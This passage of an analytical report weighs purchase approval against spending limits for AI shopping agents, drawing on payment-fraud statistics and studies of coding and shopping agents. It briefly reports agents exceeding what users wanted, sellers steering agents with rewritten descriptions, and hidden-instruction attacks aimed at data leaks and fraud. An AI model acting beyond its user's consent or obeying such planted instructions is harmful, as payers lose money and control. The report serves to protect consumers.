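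Manipulation of the payer is less common with cards, accounting for about 9% of remote card fraud by value. Agents could change this, since scammers who struggle to persuade cardholders could try to mislead their agents instead.

### Who paid for the fraud

Customers bore about €2.5 billion of the fraud losses that payment service providers reported for 2024, roughly two-thirds of the total. Their share was around 85% for credit transfers and 38% for card payments.

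The split of card losses between PSPs and customers varied widely by country. Irish PSPs bore more than 80%, while customers bore most of the losses in countries such as Hungary and Lithuania. But Irish customers bore €84 million of the €112.7 million lost to payment fraud in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Calls for Payment Safeguards as Fraud Losses Rise* (2026).

The EBA and ECB suggest that customers may bear so much of the loss on credit transfers because PSPs treat every payment that passed SCA as authorised. They also caution that authentication alone doesn't prove authorisation.

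An approval prompt can therefore move a loss onto the payer. If her agent pays €139 for boots without asking her, despite her €120 limit, her issuer very likely has to refund her. But if her banking app shows €139 and she taps to approve without reading, she probably bears the loss. The prompt leaves her better off only if she is likely to notice the price.

### Do people notice a changed payee?

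In *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (2008), AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues studied a method that many banks used at the time. The customer entered a transfer on her computer, and the bank texted her the amount, the destination account number and a code. She was supposed to check the amount and account number against what she had intended, then type the code into the computer to confirm.

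*Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010) summarises an experiment on what happens when malicious software on the user's computer changes the account number before the bank receives it. When half the digits had changed, about 21% of users failed to notice. When only one digit in eight had changed, the attack succeeded in 61% of transactions. The summary doesn't give the number of participants, so it is hard to know how precise these percentages are.

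Dynamic linking wouldn't have stopped these attacks. The bank would have tied the code to the account number it received, which already belonged to the attacker, so only the customer could have caught the change. An agent that picks a fake shop creates the same problem, because the bank then correctly links the code to the wrong payee.

An agent's purchase should be easier to check in some ways. A price of €139 means more to a payer than a string of eight digits, and a modern banking app can show the details right beside the approval button. But the shop's name may be harder to check. The customers in the experiment knew which account they wanted to pay, whereas a payer who told her agent to buy from "any shop" has no name to compare with the one on the screen.

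Alzomai and colleagues concluded that software should compare the transfer details with the bank's message. They proposed that the customer photograph her computer screen with her phone, which would read the details and check them. In a trial with 12 people, the phone read the details correctly in 49 of 60 attempts. The technique is dated, but a British bank does something similar when it checks a variable recurring payment against limits the customer set earlier.

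### Repeated requests

The same researchers warned that checking the details of every transaction would be tedious and could make users apathetic. Recent evidence on repeated requests comes from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how people respond when Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asks for permission to run a command on their computer.

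Users approved 97% of these requests. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. These high rates don't prove that users were careless, because most of the commands were probably safe.

Anthropic ran a controlled test with 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. They did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

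Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, an automated check that can replace most permission requests. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the dangerous commands it allowed, so adding human approval would have raised the share blocked only slightly, to 89.6%.

These results support the case for a product that Anthropic sells, and the testers risked none of their own code or money. A shopper who sees that €139 is about to leave her account has more reason to read the request carefully, and she needs no technical knowledge to understand it. She would probably do better than 13.6%, but we can't tell from this study how much better.

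The decline over a session matters only for agents that ask for approval often. People may tire of approving purchases if their agent orders groceries, pays for parking and buys data, especially if every request looks alike, but they won't if it only buys boots once a year.

Claude Code users also found ways to avoid permission requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. Payers who receive too many prompts might similarly give the agent a very high limit or a wallet full of stablecoins.

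Users were more critical when Claude presented a plan for approval, and rejected 39% of plans. A plan may be easier to judge than a single technical command because it describes what the agent intends to do. Some of the rejections may just have been requests for changes. Even so, the rejection rate is some evidence that a payer might give more thought to one clear mandate than to the twentieth purchase under it.

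#### When software checks for consent

Automated checks can also get consent wrong. Anthropic's earlier article reports a test on 52 real cases in which the coding agent had tried to do more than the user wanted. Auto mode missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

Software that compares purchases with instructions could easily make the same mistake when an instruction is vague, for example about whether a price limit includes delivery. Anthropic doesn't offer auto mode as a replacement for careful human review when the stakes are high.

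### How AI agents choose

Payers would have less need to approve purchases if agents reliably bought the right thing. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop to test what affects agents' choices. Each page showed eight products taken from Amazon, in two rows of four, and the agent had to buy one. The researchers randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels to measure the effect of each. Their three main models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the exact figures are out of date.

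The agents were good at following explicit instructions. They were given a budget, a colour or a brand, and in 50 trials for each task and product category, the newest models made almost no mistakes. This is encouraging for a payer who sets a limit of €120, at least when the shop lists its prices clearly.

Agents were less reliable when they had to judge value themselves. GPT-4.1 missed the cheapest of several otherwise identical products about 9% of the time when its price was only slightly lower. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to pick a product with a slightly higher rating 28.7% of the time, while the older Gemini 2.0 Flash always picked it. Missing a 1% discount on €112 costs only €1.12, and the agents made fewer mistakes when the differences were larger.

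#### Position, sellers and model updates

A product's position on the page had a larger effect. The researchers estimated it with a conditional logit model, which gives each product a score based on its position, price and other features. The probability that the agent chooses product *j* out of eight is

P(*j*) = exp(*U*<sub>j</sub>) / [exp(*U*<sub>1</sub>) + … + exp(*U*<sub>8</sub>)],

where *U*<sub>j</sub> is the product's score. For GPT-4.1, a place in the top row added 1.045 to the score, and a place in the first column added 1.122 compared with the last column. If all eight products were identical, these estimates imply that GPT-4.1 would choose the one at the top left about 37% of the time and the one at the bottom right about 4% of the time. With no position effect, each would have a 12.5% chance.

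Claude Sonnet 4 tended to pick products in the middle columns, and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to pick those in the two columns on the right. Telling an agent to ignore position made little difference. The effect persisted when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain list of product data, so giving agents direct access to shops' data may not remove it.

Sellers could exploit the agents' preferences. Another AI system used data on competitors' sales to rewrite a product's description without any change to the product itself. A single rewrite significantly increased the product's share of purchases in 25% of the experiments, and the average gain was between 2.5 and 6 percentage points, depending on the shopping agent.

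An update to the model could also change what an agent bought. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. If a payer gives an agent 30 days to find boots, the model shopping for her on day 19 might not be the one she instructed on day 1.

In 2026 tests of AP2-style agents, Louck and colleagues found that sellers could still easily steer some newer models. Cruder attacks may be getting harder. Anthropic commissioned tests of hidden instructions designed to make agents do serious harm, such as leaking data or committing financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models from 2026 running in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's automated review. These tests didn't cover subtler attacks, such as a product description that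 nudges an agent towards expensive boots.

The payer would have trouble spotting that kind of influence on an approval screen. The screen might show €112 and the shop's name, but not the seven other pairs the agent passed over. She would have to repeat much of the search herself to find out whether the agent had chosen well.

### Approve every purchase, or set firm limits?

One way to protect payers is to make them approve every purchase. Another is to ask for approval less often and have a bank or card network enforce limits on the agent's spending.

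The fraud figures for cards are better evidence for checking the payer's identity than for asking her to review the price of every purchase. SCA checks that the right person is present and, at the same time, shows her the amount and the payee. A thief with a stolen card number fails because he doesn't have the owner's phone, whether or not she reads the screen.

Checking the payer's identity once, when she sets the agent's limits, would stop a thief from setting up an agent with her card. If someone hijacked the agent later, she would have to rely on those limits to contain the loss.

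Approving each purchase makes most sense when purchases are rare, expensive or hard to undo. A payer who rarely sees a prompt is less likely to approve it without thinking, and a €900 coat justifies a few seconds of attention. She can also reject a purchase for reasons she never gave the agent, such as disliking the colour of the boots it found.

The results from Claude Code favour firm limits for frequent, small purchases. If a payer noticed bad grocery orders only as often as the testers noticed dangerous commands, she would stop about one in seven of them. A limit of €150 a month, enforced by her bank, would cap the loss even if she never looked at her phone. The mock-shop experiments add some support, because the agents followed explicit budgets much better than they judged value.

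Limits don't prevent poor choices that stay within them, and a scammer can manipulate a payer into setting a high limit, just as he can manipulate her into approving a transfer. One careless approval could then expose her to months of bad payments. A limit should therefore be low by default and expire soon, and raising it should require a new check.

Combining spending limits with payer approval seems better than using either alone. The agent could buy freely from familiar shops within a low limit, and the bank could ask the payer about anything unusual, such as an unknown shop or a high price. Claude Code similarly goes back to asking the user after auto mode has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. This would still interrupt the purchase of the boots at 3 a.m. if the bank treated every new shop as unusual.

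None of these studies tested shoppers reviewing an agent's purchases. The EBA and ECB's figures don't identify payments by agents. Allouah and colleagues' agents bought without anybody reviewing their choices, and Anthropic's testers reviewed commands instead of purchases. The evidence therefore can't show how often a payer would notice that her agent had ordered the wrong size, or whether she would lose less money with a spending limit than with an approval prompt.

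A bank could test whether approval protects payers by randomly assigning willing customers to one of two groups, one that approves each purchase and one that sets a monthly limit. It could plant some wrong sizes, inflated prices and fake shops among the agents' orders, and cancel those orders before any money moved. It should also count the purchases that customers wanted but missed because they didn't see the prompt in time.
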